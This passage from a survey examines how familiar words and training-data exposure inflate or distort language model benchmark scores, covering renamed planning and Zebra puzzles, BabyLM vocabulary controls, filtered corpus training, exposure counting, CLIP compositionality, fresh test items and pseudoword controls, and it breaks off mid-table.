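QwQ's base model, which has no training in long reasoning, showed nearly the same change when it processed the text that QwQ had written. The ability to adapt to a new meaning therefore seems to come from pretraining, and the later reasoning training seems to lead the model to write enough text to use that ability.

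To test whether the changed representations help with planning, the researchers took them from late in successful attempts and mixed them into the model's internal state early in new attempts. With the published names, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points. Representations averaged over many sets of names worked better overall than those from the same set, which suggests that the representations capture the action rather than its name.

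This evidence is weaker than the evidence that the representations change. The ten-point gain is the best result from four layers of the network, and most sets of names gained less. Mismatched representations, such as the one for stacking in place of the one for picking up, also raised accuracy in some later layers. Even random noise helped in the early layers, perhaps by weakening the words' usual meanings.

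### Mystery Zebra

The tasks in the study by Corrêa and colleagues were new, so recognising a domain could give a model a method but not an answer. With a famous puzzle, a model may also remember the answer. The Zebra puzzle and the similar Einstein puzzle give clues about items in five categories, such as pets and drinks, and the solver must place every item in a 25-cell grid. The solutions to both puzzles are on many websites.

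Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, made renamed versions of both puzzles for the Mystery Zebra benchmark. They reduced each clue to its logical form, so that "the dog-owner drinks coffee" becomes A = B, and then filled in new items. Some versions replace one to five categories, such as drinks with hobbies. Others keep the categories and replace only the items, such as yellow with azure. The score is the share of cells filled correctly, and random placement would get 20%.

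On the original Einstein puzzle, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were almost perfect. They scored close to 20% when all five categories were replaced, or when the old categories were given new items. DeepSeek-R1 kept a high score with up to two new categories but did worse with more. On the Zebra puzzle, it was the only model that still scored significantly above chance with more than two new categories.

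The most likely explanation for this drop is that the models had remembered the solutions and could not work them out. The replacements were real words, so odd strings can't explain it, and the rules were no harder. The models probably weren't just continuing a memorised text, though, since most of them did better on a rephrased Zebra puzzle than on the original wording. The familiar items may have been enough for them to recall the solution grid. The published puzzle is a semantic duplicate of every renamed version, but most of these models could make little use of it once the items had changed.

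The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because there were only three versions of each kind and Beyer and Reed left out answers in the wrong format.

### What renaming hides and what it leaves visible

Renaming the words in a problem keeps a model from using what it has read about them, such as that picking something up means holding it, or the solution to a puzzle with a zebra in it, but it doesn't change the problem's structure. Mystery Blocksworld still has four actions, two of which undo the other two, and one fact that involves no object ("harmony", for the empty hand). Few other problems have rules like this. A model that recognises them can use a standard method, such as moving every block to the table before building the required stacks, as Gemini often did in Blocksworld.

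Using a known method differs from recalling an answer. A model that knows how to solve Blocksworld must still keep track of hundreds of blocks correctly, while one that remembers the Zebra grid has nothing left to work out. A tester who wants to rule out known methods as well has to invent new rules, but a lower score could then mean that the new rules are harder. Matching the new and old tasks by the length of their shortest plans would remove some of this doubt.

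Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in the four domains it never identified are the best evidence so far that a model can plan without familiar names. But those domains were also public before the model existed, so the results don't show how well it would plan under unpublished rules.

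## Can exposure be controlled while keeping real words?

Replacing real words can make a test harder for reasons unrelated to exposure. Researchers who want to keep real words can train a small model on text they know completely, delete certain sentences before training, count what appears in an existing model's training text, or write new test items. The first two methods control exposure, and counting measures it. Writing new items prevents most leaks but doesn't control or measure exposure.

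### Testing small models on words they know

The BabyLM challenge is a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child receives. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round. In the two strict tracks, entrants could train only on a corpus of 10 million or 100 million words, which the organisers compiled from film subtitles, children's books, Wikipedia, transcripts of speech to children and other sources.

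The organisers tested the models on existing benchmarks such as BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 50%. Many test items contained words missing from the corpus, so the organisers dropped every item with a word that occurred fewer than twice in the 10-million-word version. In the next round, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), every word in an item had to occur at least twice in each of two corpora. *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models trained on the language that individual children heard, required only one occurrence of each token.

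These filters set a minimum for exposure but no maximum. They prevent failures caused by unfamiliar words, which is the opposite of the problem with "hedgehog" in COGS. A word that passes the filter may well have appeared in the context that a test is meant to withhold. But the corpus is public and small enough to search, so a researcher can at least check whether it did.

The main drawback is that the models have to be small. This matters less for grammar than one might expect. The best BabyLM model trained on 100 million words scored 85% on BLiMP, and Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 84%. But researchers couldn't use such a small model to study planning or advanced mathematics.

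Filtering a benchmark by vocabulary also changes the test. Zorro is a suite of sentence pairs that Philip Huebner and colleagues built in 2021 for models trained on speech to children. *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input* (2024) rebuilt the suite from the words shared by the study's five training corpora. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) used all of Zorro and warned that its results were not comparable with those from the filtered version.

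Even if two models both know a word, one may have seen it a thousand times as often as the other. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) studied how much this matters by training small models from scratch on either speech to children or the same amount of Wikipedia text. The model trained on speech to children scored higher on Zorro (76% against 69%) but lower on CLAMS, a test of subject-verb agreement (60% against 71%).

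The researchers suspected that word frequencies were distorting these comparisons, so they built a new agreement test, FIT-CLAMS. Every noun and verb in it occurs in both training corpora. They sorted the words into ten frequency levels and picked one noun and one verb from each level. They did this twice, once using the frequencies in speech to children and once using those in Wikipedia. A word's frequency can differ greatly between the two. "Daddy" occurs 7,028 times in the English speech corpus and five times in the Wikipedia one.

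| Training text | Frequencies used to pick the test words | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | Speech to children | 63% | 78% | 73% |
| Speech to children | Wikipedia | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Wikipedia | Speech to children | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 75% | 88% | 82% |

The models trained on Wikipedia did better with both sets of words, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain why the others did worse. But the French model trained on speech to children lost 11 points when the test words came from Wikipedia's frequency levels, although it had seen all of them in training. Checking only that each word occurs once or twice in training would not have revealed this drop.

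Both models also scored higher on FIT-CLAMS than on CLAMS. Padovani and colleagues attribute this to the removal of unknown words, but they had also changed the scoring, from the probability of the whole sentence to that of the verb alone. Choosing carefully matched words by hand limited them to at most ten nouns and ten verbs per language.

### Deleting the evidence before training

A researcher who pretrains a model from scratch can withhold a word or structure from all of its training data, which COGS cannot do. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) did this for 15 grammatical phenomena in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*.

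They started with 83 million tokens of Wikipedia text and wrote a filter for each phenomenon. In one BLiMP item, a model should prefer "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" to "A sketch of lights don't appear". The filter for this item removes every sentence with a phrase like "of lights" attached to the subject, or 18.5% of the corpus. A model trained on the rest can still learn that verbs agree with their subjects and that such phrases attach to objects. To get the item right, it has to combine the two, much as a model tested on COGS must do for "The cake on the table burned".

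Three of the filters target particular words instead of a whole structure. One deletes every sentence in which a verb that BLiMP uses in the passive, such as "insulted", is passive. It keeps passives of other verbs and active sentences with "insulted". This is the same design as the lexical items in COGS, except that the withheld context is missing from all of the model's training data.

The researchers trained 160 models, half Transformers and half recurrent networks, on the filtered corpora and on the full one. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis, reports that on the phenomena whose sentences had been deleted, the Transformers averaged 68.8% and the recurrent networks 66.7%. Most models trained on filtered corpora lost little accuracy on these items compared with models trained on the full corpus, though the "sketch of lights" items were among the exceptions.

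Accuracy may understate the effect of filtering, because it depends only on which sentence got the higher probability. In some cases, filtering narrowed the gap between the two probabilities without changing their order. If the correct sentence still has the higher probability, accuracy stays the same even when the gap shrinks a lot.

If the direct evidence is gone, the models must have learned from something else. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tried to find it. They trained five Transformers of the same design on the full corpus and estimated how much each training sentence had helped with a given phenomenon, using this approximation:

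change in test loss if sentence i is removed ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

N is the number of training sentences, gᵢ describes how training on sentence i shifts each of the model's weights, and q describes how the loss on the test pairs responds to each weight. H⁻¹ corrects for the way the weights interact. A large positive score means the model would do worse without the sentence. The researchers also rescaled the scores so that sentences with an unusually large gᵢ would not dominate.

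For each phenomenon, they deleted the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that the filter would have left in, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model. Accuracy fell 3 to 44 points more than when they deleted random sentences of similar length and word frequency, with a median difference of about 12 points. Deleting 60,000 sentences that only shared vocabulary with the test items lowered accuracy less.

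Many of the influential sentences resemble the tested structure without matching it. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped models choose between "themselves" and "itself" in much more complicated sentences, and "It is not positioned to compete with those products" helped them choose between "this sketch" and "this sketches".

The largest drops may be misleading, since many were on phenomena the models had barely learned. On one type of question, accuracy was only 31% before any deletion. BLiMP also generates its sentences from templates, so Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for these phenomena the deletions may only have shifted preferences tied to the templates.

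These experiments support the earlier point that deleting every sentence with "hedgehog" as an object would not restore the COGS test. To make sure a model sees the word only once, a researcher would have to delete almost every sentence about hedgehogs.

Filters can also miss sentences because they rely on automatic grammatical analysis, which makes mistakes. Patil and colleagues deliberately deleted too much rather than too little, but Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples their filters had missed. The bigger obstacle is the computation needed for retraining, which makes the approach infeasible for current frontier models. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models with parts of the data removed, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours even though each model had only 67 million parameters.

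### Counting what a language model has read

Counting takes fewer resources because it works on existing models. But the training data has to be public, and someone has to index it for fast search.

Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, used such indexes for four models from the OLMo and Pythia families, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They split each test item into overlapping sequences of seven tokens and counted how often each sequence occurred in the training data. Each sequence g then got a popularity from 1 to 10, according to where its count ranked among all those in the test set. The score of an item x is the average over its set of sequences G:

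IPS(x) = (1/|G|) Σ popularity(g)

For multiple-choice tests, one study calculated how much more popular the correct option was than the wrong one. Models did better on items where this difference was large, by up to 20% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. On four grammar tests from BLiMP, popularity had little effect.

This correlation doesn't prove that exposure to the wording caused the higher scores. People write down sensible ways of doing things more often than silly ones, so the right answer to a practical question often uses more common phrases than a wrong one. Even a model that understood the question perfectly would show some of the same correlation.

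The researchers therefore also changed the wording. They replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. The synonyms were usually rarer in the training data than the originals. These are some of the results for OLMo 7B:

| Test | Original words | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 70.8% | 54.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 79.2% | 64.6% |
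| COPA (cause and effect) | 85.0% | 65.0% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 69.1% | 62.3% |
| Agreement of "this" or "those" with a noun | 94.7% | 83.1% |
| Agreement of verbs with their subjects | 89.7% | 76.0% |

Ruzzetti and colleagues conclude that models depend on familiar wording for all these tasks, but less for grammar. The claim about grammar is doubtful, because scores drop by 12 and 14 points on the two agreement tests, almost as much as the 15 points on PIQA.

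A likely explanation is that some synonyms spoiled the items. A synonym may fit a different sense of the original word, or sound wrong in the same construction. The researchers asked another language model to compare 50 original and altered sentences per task, and it judged that about 95% had the same meaning. But an altered sentence can keep its meaning and no longer be good English. Clumsy sentences could therefore account for part of the drop on every test, a milder form of the problem with pseudowords.

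The study also gives some evidence that the effect of wording is separate from the effect of leaked items. The researchers checked for several signs of memorisation, including whether a model could complete a test item word for word from its first half. None of these signs predicted which items a model got right better than always guessing that it would succeed.

### Seen and unseen combinations in images

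Researchers have also counted exposure for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Two studies seem to disagree about how well it handles new combinations.

Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (2026), studied binding, or connecting each attribute with the right object. For example, to match a picture of a red cube and a blue ball, a model has to reject the caption "a blue cube and a red ball". On artificial images, all nine versions of CLIP they tested became steadily less accurate as the tests moved from combinations seen in training to unseen ones.

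They then looked at ARO VG-A, an established benchmark in which the wrong caption swaps two attributes. They used COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, as a stand-in for the models' training data. COCO contained 79.8% of the attribute-object combinations in the correct captions, but only 41.8% of those in the wrong captions. A model could therefore get many items right by choosing the caption with the more familiar combinations, without checking which object in the picture has which attribute.

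The ranking of the models changed when the researchers kept only items in which all or none of the combinations occurred in COCO. But only 1.2% of the items contained no combination from COCO. If nearly every item in a benchmark is familiar, counting can reveal the problem, but too few unfamiliar items remain for a good test. Accuracy also fell on two other benchmarks, though those results were noisier.

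*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* reports more encouraging results. The researchers selected samples from two collections of captioned photographs, keeping those whose objects had each appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. In the task of finding the right picture for a caption, between 17% and 44% of samples met this condition, depending on the training data. The models did about as well on these samples as on those with familiar combinations of objects.

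To relate accuracy to how often a model had seen each object separately, the researchers used the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

If a model has seen one object 10,000 times and another 100 times, the geometric mean is 1,000, while the arithmetic mean is 5,050. A single rare object sharply lowers the geometric mean, which fits the idea that a model has to recognise every object to find the right picture.

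The two studies probably reached different conclusions because they used different tasks. To find a photo of a dog and a skateboard, a model only has to detect both objects, but to tell a red cube and a blue ball from a blue cube and a red ball, it also has to track which color belongs to which object. The 2025 study warned that its results might not extend to attributes in scenes with several objects.

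*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) suggests that this weakness isn't built into CLIP's design. The researchers trained similar models from scratch on artificial scenes and varied the share of possible objects that appeared in training from 10% to 90%. The models were bad at recognising new combinations of attributes when coverage was low but almost perfect when it was high, even though every test object was new. Failure on unseen combinations can therefore come from either the type of model or gaps in its training data, and researchers can't determine which from a count made after training.

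### Writing new test items

Many benchmark makers now try to stay ahead of leaks by constantly adding new items. For example, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench collect recent questions and programming problems. This helps against copied items but does nothing about lexical exposure.

In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can correct a speech recogniser's mistakes in West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers. The usual test recordings use sentences from public sources such as Wikipedia, which the models may have memorised. The researchers therefore recorded 103 sentences from a storybook with no electronic version online and 100 sentences that a native speaker wrote for the study.

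With GPT-5.1's best corrections, the word error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.9% on the public sentences and from 21.1% to 13.8% on the new ones. Both are reductions of about a third, so leaked sentences can't explain the improvement.

But the new sentences still consist of ordinary Frisian words, and GPT-5.1 can correct them only because it was trained on Frisian text. In one of the public sentences, the recogniser wrote the word for "information evening" as two words, and GPT-5.1 correctly joined them into "ynformaasjejûn". The researchers wanted to use what GPT-5.1 had learned from that text, so exposure is not a flaw in their test. Exposure would be a flaw in a test like COGS, where even a new sentence such as "The plumber thanked the hedgehog" uses a word the model has already seen in the same role.

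New items don't rule out every kind of contamination. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) uses a group of language models to write a new set of questions for each run. Apartsin and Aperstein call these questions contamination-free and report that none of them overlaps word for word with five public benchmarks. This rules out exact copies from those benchmarks, but the models that write the questions learned from web text, so they could easily produce a familiar problem in different words.

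Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, are more cautious and point out that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee a clean test. They regularly collect new fiction, news, code and scientific papers, and measure how well models predict the text. The score is the size a text could be compressed to using a model's predictions, as a percentage of its original size, so lower is better.

Exposure to similar text probably helps a lot on this measure. In July 2026, OLMo-3-32B was close to Gemma-4-31B on new English fiction, at 9.6% to Gemma's 9.2%, but far behind on new encyclopedia articles in other languages, at 9.2% to Gemma's 6.1%. The articles were all too new to have leaked in the usual way, but a model trained on more Polish or Korean will predict new text in those languages better.

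### Which remedy helps against which threat

The table compares these methods with pseudowords. Its entries for controlled vocabularies and filtered training apply to a researcher who trained the model from scratch and can search all of its training data.

| Threat | Controlled vocabulary | Filtered training | Counted exposure | New items | Pseudowords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of test items in the training data | Can be found | Can be deleted | Can be found | Mostly prevented | Original item may still have leaked |
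| Semantic duplicates | Hard to find | Hard to delete | Missed by exact counts | Still possible | Still possible |
| Word seen in the withheld context | Can be checked | Deleted, apart from filter errors | Measured | No effect | Prevented if the string is new |
| Word familiar from other contexts | Limited by the small corpus | Mostly remains | Measured | No effect | Prevented if the string is new |
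| Test words that are strange to the model | Mostly prevented | No new problem | No new problem | No new problem | Often made worse |
| Main cost | Only small models | Retraining for every phenomenon | Needs public, indexed data | Constant renewal | Lower scores are hard to interpret |

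## Does a lower score with pseudowords mean the original score was inflated?

A lower score with pseudowords doesn't always mean the original score was inflated. If only the words in a test change and a model then scores lower, either the real words helped it or the pseudowords hindered it. The original score is inflated only if it includes help that the test's designers wanted to exclude. This is a question of construct validity, since it depends on which ability the test is supposed to measure and whether knowing the words is part of that ability.

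Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow a distinction from developmental psychology. A test can be hard because it requires a lot of the ability being tested, or because of its task demands, which are difficulties unrelated to that ability. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder. Presenting the same sums as stories changes the task demands, so a child who fails the story version may still be able to add.

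### Three parts of a drop

When a model scores lower with pseudowords, the drop can have three parts:

- **Exposure advantage:** the model had read the real words in the contexts that the test withholds.
- **Cost of strange forms:** the model has to read and copy strings that its tokeniser splits awkwardly.
- **Lost word knowledge:** the model no longer knows things about the word that are a normal part of the ability, such as that a hedgehog is an animal.

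Suppose a test has 100 sentences and its designers want to know whether a model can use a word it knows well in a new context. A model gets 90 right with real words and 60 with pseudowords. Many explanations fit this drop of 30 points, including these three:

| | Exposure advantage | Cost of strange forms | Lost word knowledge | Fair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 30 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
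| Explanation B | 10 | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Explanation C | 0 | 20 | 10 | 90 |

The fair score is the original score minus the exposure advantage. It could be anywhere from the pseudoword score to the original score, and those two scores alone aren't enough to determine it.

Suppose the tester also tries the pseudowords in contexts that are in the training set, and the score falls from 95 to 75. Withheld contexts can't explain this 20-point drop. If strange forms and lost knowledge lower the score as much in new contexts as in familiar ones, exposure accounts for only about 10 of the original 30 points, as in explanation B.

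The fair score also depends on the aim of the test. COGS is stricter than this invented test because it allows only one example of each held-out word. By that standard, everything a model learned about hedgehogs in pretraining is an unfair advantage, including the word knowledge that added five points. The fair score in explanation B then drops from 80 to 75, even though the model's answers are the same.

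Adding up the parts like this is a simplification, because a model may cope with a strange word or a new context but not with both at once. Some parts can also be negative. When models had all the documents they needed in SynthWorlds, they did better with invented names, perhaps because remembered facts distracted them when the names were real. If exposure adds ten points to a score and distraction takes ten away, replacing the words will not change the score, so the advantage from exposure will go unnoticed.

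### Controls that separate the parts

Testers need matched versions of a test, with the same structure but different words. Gu and colleagues point out that if a test exists only in an invented version, failure is ambiguous, because the reasoning may be too hard for the model.

Models without pretraining help measure how much the strange forms themselves lower scores. "Hedgehog" is as new to these models as "bahufowu", so if their scores drop when pseudowords replace real words, the drop can't come from prior exposure or word knowledge. If their scores don't drop, the result is less informative, because a pretrained model may still find odd strings harder after its pretraining on ordinary English.

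People who have never studied a language can serve a similar purpose, as in the trial with respelled puzzles. If they do worse on the respelled version, the respelling itself makes the puzzles harder, though the effect may be larger or smaller for a model, which reads tokens instead of letters.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, also used comprehension checks, much simpler questions about the altered conditions. For example, if a model has to add in base 9 and correctly answers that 10 comes after 8, it has at least understood the instruction.

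*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) and *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) also tested both people and models on altered problems. All the studies in the table compared an original version with an altered one, and the last column lists their other controls.

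| Study | What changed | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Held-out words in COGS | Replaced words in familiar contexts; a model without pretraining, for new embeddings only |
| Sun and colleagues | Words in COGS, SCAN and GeoQuery | Four models without pretraining |
| Khouja and colleagues | Spelling of whole languages | People; puzzles with essential information removed |
| Gu and colleagues | Names and dates | A condition with all necessary documents |
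| Corrêa and colleagues | Names in planning tasks | A conventional planner |
| Wu and colleagues | Conditions of familiar tasks | Comprehension checks |
| Lewis and Mitchell | Alphabets, symbols and layout in analogies | People; comprehension checks |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Content of logic problems | People; content that supports or contradicts the right answer |

### The case for the lower score

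A model that has learned a general procedure should be able to apply it under any names. Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function

f_w : X → Y

where X is the set of possible inputs, Y is the set of outputs, and w is the "world", or the conditions under which the task applies. For addition, the usual world is base 10. An ordinary test set has new inputs but keeps the usual world, so it can't distinguish a model that can add from one that can add only in base 10. Changing the world can.

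The researchers altered 11 tasks in this way. Models had to add in base 9, predict the output of programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 beat chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently did worse than on the originals. The researchers concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

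By the same argument, a pseudoword score measures what a model can do without relying on what it learned about particular words, so it should predict better than the original score how the model will reason about things absent from its training data. The argument is strongest in planning, where a conventional planner solves the renamed tasks as easily as the originals, which shows that renaming did not make the tasks themselves harder.

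Outside planning, equal difficulty is harder to establish. Wu and colleagues say that a drop in score shows reliance on the usual conditions only if both versions are about equally hard. Most people know their sums in base 10 by heart and would add more slowly in base 9, but that wouldn't show that they don't understand addition.

### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

Researchers have debated this problem at length in the case of letter-string analogies. In a typical example, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver must change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023, three psychologists reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy, including this one.

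Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar problems in training. They shuffled the alphabet, so that "z" might come after "f", and used steps of two letters instead of one in some problems. GPT-3 did much worse than people on almost every type of problem. Hodel and West used the human scores only to confirm that the altered problems were valid.

Lewis and Mitchell found a similar pattern with 28 shuffled alphabets and several made of symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got worse, especially with symbols. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% of these problems right, and the best model, GPT-3, got 49%. On problems that required an extra step, such as applying the change to a longer string, people averaged 36%.

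Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a shuffled alphabet adds a task demand. They argued that a model has to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and that language models are bad at counting. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it mostly used to look up those positions. It then got 70 of 120 problems right, about as well as people did. It did equally well with a newly shuffled alphabet, so leaked problems can't explain the result.

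Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the problems require counting, since a solver only has to see which letter comes next in the alphabet printed in the prompt. GPT-4 could do this in their comprehension checks, where it named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one at least 97% of the time.

They have the better argument for problems with steps of one letter, but counting is a more plausible obstacle when the step is two. In nine of ten problems that extended a sequence by a step of two, GPT-4 treated the step as one without using code to measure it, and got the answer wrong.

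Some of the improvement with code could have come from reasoning rather than better counting. Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 reason at length before answering when it had code, but told it to give only the answer when it didn't. Even with code, GPT-4 got all 20 problems about repairing a faulty sequence wrong, although 16 of its answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example.

Another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests suggests that unfamiliar symbols do not always lower scores much. In a digit matrix, the solver fills in the missing cell of a three-by-three grid. When symbols replaced the digits, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 81% to 79%, although the symbol version left out problems that depend on the order of the digits. When the test kept the digits but varied the position of the missing cell, which had always been in the bottom right corner, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 48%. People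 scored 77%, slightly better than before. GPT-4 could locate the missing cell, so it could interpret the new layout but could not use the patterns as well.

All of these models are now old. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a related test in which Claude 3 matched people while GPT-4 and a large Llama model fell short. More recently, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer planning tasks after renaming. The older drops show that the models of the time depended on familiar material, but they are weak evidence about current models.

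### People also reason worse without familiar content

In the Wason selection task, psychologists show people four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7 and give them a rule: if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. People have to choose only the cards they need to turn over to check the rule. The correct choice is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose 3 instead of 7. They do much better on a version with the same logic in which the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

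Psychologists call this a content effect. Lampinen and colleagues tested for it in people and in several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2, using new problems to avoid contamination. On the Wason task, the people as a group did no better than chance, but the 15% who took longest to answer beat chance on realistic rules, though not on arbitrary ones. Most of the models also did better on realistic rules.

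In a second task, people and models judged whether arguments were logically valid. One invalid argument says that all students read and some readers write essays, so some students must write essays. People often accept it because the conclusion is believable, but they are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. The models showed the same bias. With nonsense words, both people and models leaned slightly towards calling arguments valid. In a third task, which required only very simple inferences such as reversing "bigger than", content had no detectable effect on people or models.

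*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later work that found the same bias in language models across a wider range of logical rules.

These results support the view that nonsense words remove something reasoners normally use. If people also do worse without familiar content, a model's lower score is not evidence that it can't reason, or that it reasons in a fundamentally different way from people.

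But a drop in people's scores doesn't show that the original score was fair. Someone who solves the drinking-age problem but fails the version with letters may know how bars work without knowing much logic. For the same reason, Berko did not credit children with knowing a general rule if they could say "glasses" but not "tasses".

Real content raises scores when the believable answer is correct and lowers them when it isn't, so a test's result depends on its mix of items. Nonsense words remove both effects, but so does using equal numbers of helpful and misleading items, which avoids introducing strange strings. Another problem with the nonsense version of the Wason task is that it changed the required inferences as well as the words.

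### Choosing the score that fits the question

Kim and colleagues don't recommend a single score for every purpose, because the right test depends on the question. Someone can reasonably agree with them and still accept that T5's original COGS score was too high for its original purpose.

The original score is the relevant one for a program that will mostly process ordinary English words. A hospital whose records constantly include new drug names would learn more from the scores with random strings. Kim and colleagues point out that even these lower scores were competitive, and sometimes higher than those of methods designed for compositional generalisation.

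The original score can still be misused. Kim and colleagues consider it misleading to present a pretrained model's COGS score as compositional generalisation if the test had no control for exposure.

### When the training data leave the answer open

All of these arguments depend on the assumption that a learner without earlier exposure could work out the right answer from the training set. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) argue that this is true of only some COGS items.

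They call a task fair if the training data clearly indicate one answer. English adjectives show how a task can fail this standard. Most adjectives can appear both after a verb and before a noun, as in "the cat is sleepy" and "the sleepy cat". But "asleep" can't come before a noun, so "the asleep cat" is wrong. If a learner has seen a new adjective only after a verb, it can't know whether the adjective behaves like "sleepy" or like "asleep".

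The researchers compared two types of COGS item. In one, the name "Paula" appears in training only by itself, with its formula, and the model is then tested on sentences that contain it. They consider this fair because Paula's formula has the same format as those of other names, so the model can infer that Paula is a name, and other names appear in training as both subjects and objects.

The other is the structural type, in which phrases like "on the table" attach only to objects in training but to subjects in the test. A learner can't tell from the training examples whether the language allows such phrases on subjects.

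To test this explanation, the researchers changed the evidence in the training set. They used ReCOGS, a revised version of COGS with fewer distracting quirks in its formulas, and trained a small Transformer from scratch:

| Change to the training set | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paula gets a formula like a verb's | Names as subjects | 92% | 3% |
| | Names as objects | 81% | 19% |
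| No name appears as a subject | Names as subjects | 92% | 22% |
| | Names as objects | 81% | 40% |
| Phrases with "beside" appear on subjects | Phrases on subjects | 4% | 87% |

So the model could solve the fair items only while it had both kinds of evidence. Once it had seen one preposition in the new position, it could also solve most of the supposedly unfair items. The 87% may be somewhat too high if the test included phrases with "beside", which were no longer new.

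Two further measurements fit the explanation. When Paula had a verb's formula, the similarity between its embedding and those of other names fell from 0.068 to 0.009, though even the higher figure is low on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction. The researchers also trained a small model only on the benchmark's English sentences. By its predictions, a preposition was more unexpected after a subject (5.35 on average) than after an object (0.89). The difficulty therefore seems to start with the sentence, before the model writes any formula.

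Jabbar and colleagues then finetuned a pretrained T5, whose pretraining data must have included many such phrases attached to subjects. It got 76% of these items right, compared with 0% for a small network without pretraining in an earlier study. T5 is also about 50 times as large, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

This result contrasts with COGS, where pretraining raised T5's accuracy on the structural items only from 0% to 5%. The two figures don't cover exactly the same items, but the most likely reason for the contrast is that the original formulas kept T5 from using what it had learned about English. Pretraining on plain text can therefore help with new structures as well as individual words, if the formulas allow the model to use what it learned.

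The researchers recommend using pretrained models, or building in some assumptions about grammar, so that a learner has a basis for the intended answer. They also want benchmark designers to describe in advance how a learner could reach that answer. They know of Kim and colleagues' objection to pretrained models but think the test remains sound as long as pretraining includes no sentences paired with formulas. T5 meets this condition because it came out a year before COGS.

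The two groups are again asking different questions. If a model's pretraining data included phrases attached to subjects, the test can show whether the model can write formulas for them, but not whether it would have accepted such phrases if it had never read one.

Kim and Smolensky had tried to show that the harder task is fair by giving people a version of it. Adults learned a small invented language in which adjectives described only objects during training. When they later had to describe subjects, they used adjectives more often than chance would predict. A second experiment used a type of sentence that English does not allow, to keep people from copying English.

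Jabbar and colleagues reply that adults are "highly pretrained" too, and bring years of language to the task. They also think the second experiment leaves it unclear what people meant by their sentences. Someone describing a circle that cracked when it hit a triangle may have meant "the broken circle hit the triangle", which is normal English. Both points weaken the comparison with a model trained from scratch. But the researchers accept that nobody yet knows how far people can generalise to new structures, so people may still manage with less evidence than these models need.

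The fairness argument mostly doesn't excuse failures on pseudowords. The training sentence "The bahufowu ate the cake" and its formula show that "bahufowu" is a noun, and thousands of other sentences show nouns as objects. The lexical items therefore remain fair with pseudowords by Jabbar and colleagues' own standard. T5 used new embeddings correctly in familiar positions but failed in new ones, even though its training data contained the evidence it needed. The argument would apply if the training sentences didn't show what kind of word a pseudoword is, or if they left out a context for all words of that kind.

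### Points, percentages and odds

Even after separating the causes of a drop, researchers have to decide how to measure its size. Different measures can give opposite answers about which model lost more, as with these two invented models:

| | Real words | Pseudowords | Points lost | Share of score lost | Fall in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 72% | 18 | 20% | 1.25 |
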